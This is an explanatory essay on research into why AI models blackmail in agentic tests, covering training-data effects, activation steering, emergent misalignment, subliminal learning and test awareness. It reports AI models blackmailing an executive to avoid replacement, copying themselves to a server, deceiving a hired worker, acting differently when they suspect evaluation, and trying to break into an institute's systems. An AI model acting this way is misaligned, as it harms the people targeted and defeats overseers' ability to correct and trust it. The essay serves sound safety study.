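Critics often respond to such tests by saying that the models are acting out stories about rogue AI, so the results are weak evidence of real danger. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar argument about two comparable tests. In one, GPT-4 persuaded a hired worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The essay notes that the web is full of accounts of the trouble captchas cause visually impaired people, which made this excuse statistically likely. In the other, researchers told a model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and gave it an email explaining how to copy itself to a new server, which it then did. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and deceive people to avoid shutdown,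 unless people tell them to.

The point about instructions applies to some of the blackmail results. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no assigned goal. But Claude Opus 4's rate fell only from 96% to 86%, even though the emails said its replacement had the same priorities.

The copied-fiction response combines two claims, that text about AI causes the blackmail and that the blackmail is therefore harmless. Anthropic accepts much of the first claim. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming mainly "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

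### Changing what models read about AI

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's full account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but concluded that this training had mostly failed to prevent it. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that when the model could send emails by itself, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way its original training text had led it to expect an AI to act. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

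They then trained models on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. A large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This is good evidence that text about AI can influence whether a model resorts to blackmail. It doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, since good examples could also counteract a tendency that came from elsewhere, such as stories about human blackmailers. Another experiment used no stories about AI, only conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on these conversations achieved the same improvement as training on scenarios modelled on the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

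Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly by training models of 6.9 billion weights on different text. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. They had based the artificial documents on some of these scenarios and held the others back. The models chose the harmful action at these rates:

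| Training text | Scenarios used for the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's lower rates support the causal claim. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show that the stories in particular were the cause. Adding documents about bad AI had a small effect in the scenarios they were based on and none in the others. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rates of 45% and 51% may partly reflect weak models with no clear preference.

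The effect of the bad examples reversed after all four models received the same chat training. The model trained on extra documents about bad AI then chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. The benefit of good examples lasted. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

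The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than handling a company's email. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves.

### Turning desperation up and down

Sofroniew and colleagues studied the blackmail using emotion directions they had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the team raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% by strengthening the "desperate" direction and suppressing the "calm" one, and reduced it to zero by steering the other way. These experiments changed what the model did, unlike the decoding results that Barenholtz partly reproduced with static embeddings. The 22% starting rate is well above the near-zero rate that Anthropic reports for Sonnet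 4.5, so the model version or scenario probably differed.

An independent test on Google's Gemma 3 12B found a similar pattern. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* reports that the model blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs without steering, 13% when steered towards calm and 80% when steered towards desperation. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so the rise could easily be due to chance, but the drop is large enough to be convincing.

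The same test shows why such experiments need controls. By the end of the model's written reasoning, a probe on its activations could partly predict whether the model would blackmail. Removing the probe's direction cut blackmail to zero, but only because the model produced gibberish. Steering strongly towards calm also eliminated blackmail, and 73% of the outputs still made sense. Random changes of the same size left no sensible outputs, so general damage alone doesn't explain the effect of steering towards calm.

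Goldenberg and Gross doubt that such directions amount to emotions. Fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, but Goldenberg and Gross see evidence only that Claude represents emotional concepts and that these representations influence its output. The representations can influence blackmail whether or not they count as emotions.

The steering results are compatible with the models having learned blackmail from fiction, where desperate characters often do terrible things. If they did, they learned how a character's state affects the character's actions and applied that to a new situation, which is more than learning which sentences tend to follow one another.

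### Bad behaviour learned from code

In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws, after which the models gave toxic answers to general questions. This didn't happen after training on secure code, or on flawed code presented as teaching material.

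The difference between the two sets of flawed code is hard to explain by copying, because neither contained a story about an evil AI. They differed in the apparent reason for the flaws, which suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of character who would write such code without disclosing the flaws.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that could steer the model towards such behaviour. In the training text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. Turning up single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents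 for the features' sources and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

This research supports the idea that the behavior comes from text, but from a broader range of text than stories about rogue AI. It also helps explain why training on a small amount of flawed code can have such wide effects, since the code may strengthen a character the model already represents. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations recorded before the narrow training how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would become.

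Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training, but found it highly sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length turned out to explain most of the recovery. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread is "emergent" if the base model already represents the narrow task and the wider questions in similar ways.

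### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning goes further, because the training text need not contain any meaningful words. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced:

1. **A teacher model receives a preference.** Its prompt tells it to love cats, for example, and then asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
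2. **Researchers filter the lists.** They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. **A student model trains on what remains.** It never sees the prompt about cats, but when someone asks for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats more often than before.

Word counts from the student's new training text could not predict this, because the text contains only numbers. The numbers must still carry some statistical trace of the teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues cite a study in which the effect disappeared when researchers excluded from training the tokens that the teacher and student would have predicted differently.

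Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on a common shortcut called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r determines how much the matrices can change, and α scales the change. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W₀ has 16 million weights, but at rank 8, A and B together have only 64,000. With so few weights to train, the easiest way for the student to match the teacher's numbers may be to adopt part of the teacher's preference. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

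Subliminal learning also depended on the prompt. In one set-up, a student trained under the default prompt for Alibaba's Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT instead, the figure was 19.9%. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on behaviour, at least in open models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained those models through a service whose method OpenAI hasn't published, so this explanation may not cover them.

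### A scene that looks written

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still doubt that the blackmail rates apply to ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers revised the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They put the affair, the deadline and the replacement close together, and they acknowledge a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage must go off. A model trained on many stories may use the affair because a well-made plot would. If the model treats the whole scene as fiction, it is writing about blackmail rather than threatening a real person.

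Models do often suspect a test. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Over 500 runs, this was the result:

| What the model wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| This is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |

The remaining runs gave no clear answer. Anthropic infers that the tests may underestimate how often models would misbehave in real situations. This counts against the idea that models blackmail because they know that nothing is at stake, but not conclusively, because the model sorted the runs itself, and a model acting out a thriller would also have its character treat the danger as real.

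The same uncertainty affects reassuring results. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on this test, but a model could get the same score partly because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. Later Claude models had no such training, so their scores are better evidence of a general improvement, though Anthropic says it can't rule out harmful actions in situations it hasn't tested.

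### When the system can act

A blackmail email does the same damage to its recipient whether the model that sent it wants to survive or is imitating a character who does, so explaining the behaviour as role-play doesn't show that it is safe. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the idea that today's models have an instinct for self-preservation, told Quanta Magazine that if such systems had access to someone's bank account, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects". According to an older sceptical essay in The Wire Science, there is "zero chance" that a chatbot will rebel, but chatbots will kill people if we give them power they are unfit to hold.

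The danger from a system that can act depends on how often it meets a risky situation and what it does there:

expected harmful acts = tasks × P(risky situation) × P(harmful act | risky situation)

Suppose a model handles 10 million tasks, one in 100,000 resembles the blackmail scenario, and the model acts harmfully in 10% of those. It would act harmfully ten times, whether or not it learned the behaviour from novels.

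A model's actions can also have effects outside a test, whatever the model believes about the situation. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking evaluation that a configuration error made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service on the open internet. The code ran on a real computer and the attempt set off a security alert, but it did no damage.

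The behaviour's origin in text matters for predicting and preventing it. If a model is copying a role from stories, it should misbehave mostly in situations that resemble them, and different training text should help, as it did for Kutasov and colleagues. A model with a lasting aim of its own might look for ways to pursue it in ordinary situations too. That would be more dangerous, but the blackmail tests don't show it. Anthropic had seen no such blackmail in real use when it published the tests. A simple instruction is not enough to prevent the behaviour, since Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 37% of runs when the researchers told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

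The data claim is therefore partly right about blackmail, since text about AI affects how models behave, although stories about bad AI had much weaker effects than stories about good AI. The mechanism claim fits the evidence poorly, because steering towards calm reduced blackmail in two models and training on flawed code changed behaviour far beyond programming. Even if the blackmail were copied from fiction, that would not make the risk low for any system that can send the email.
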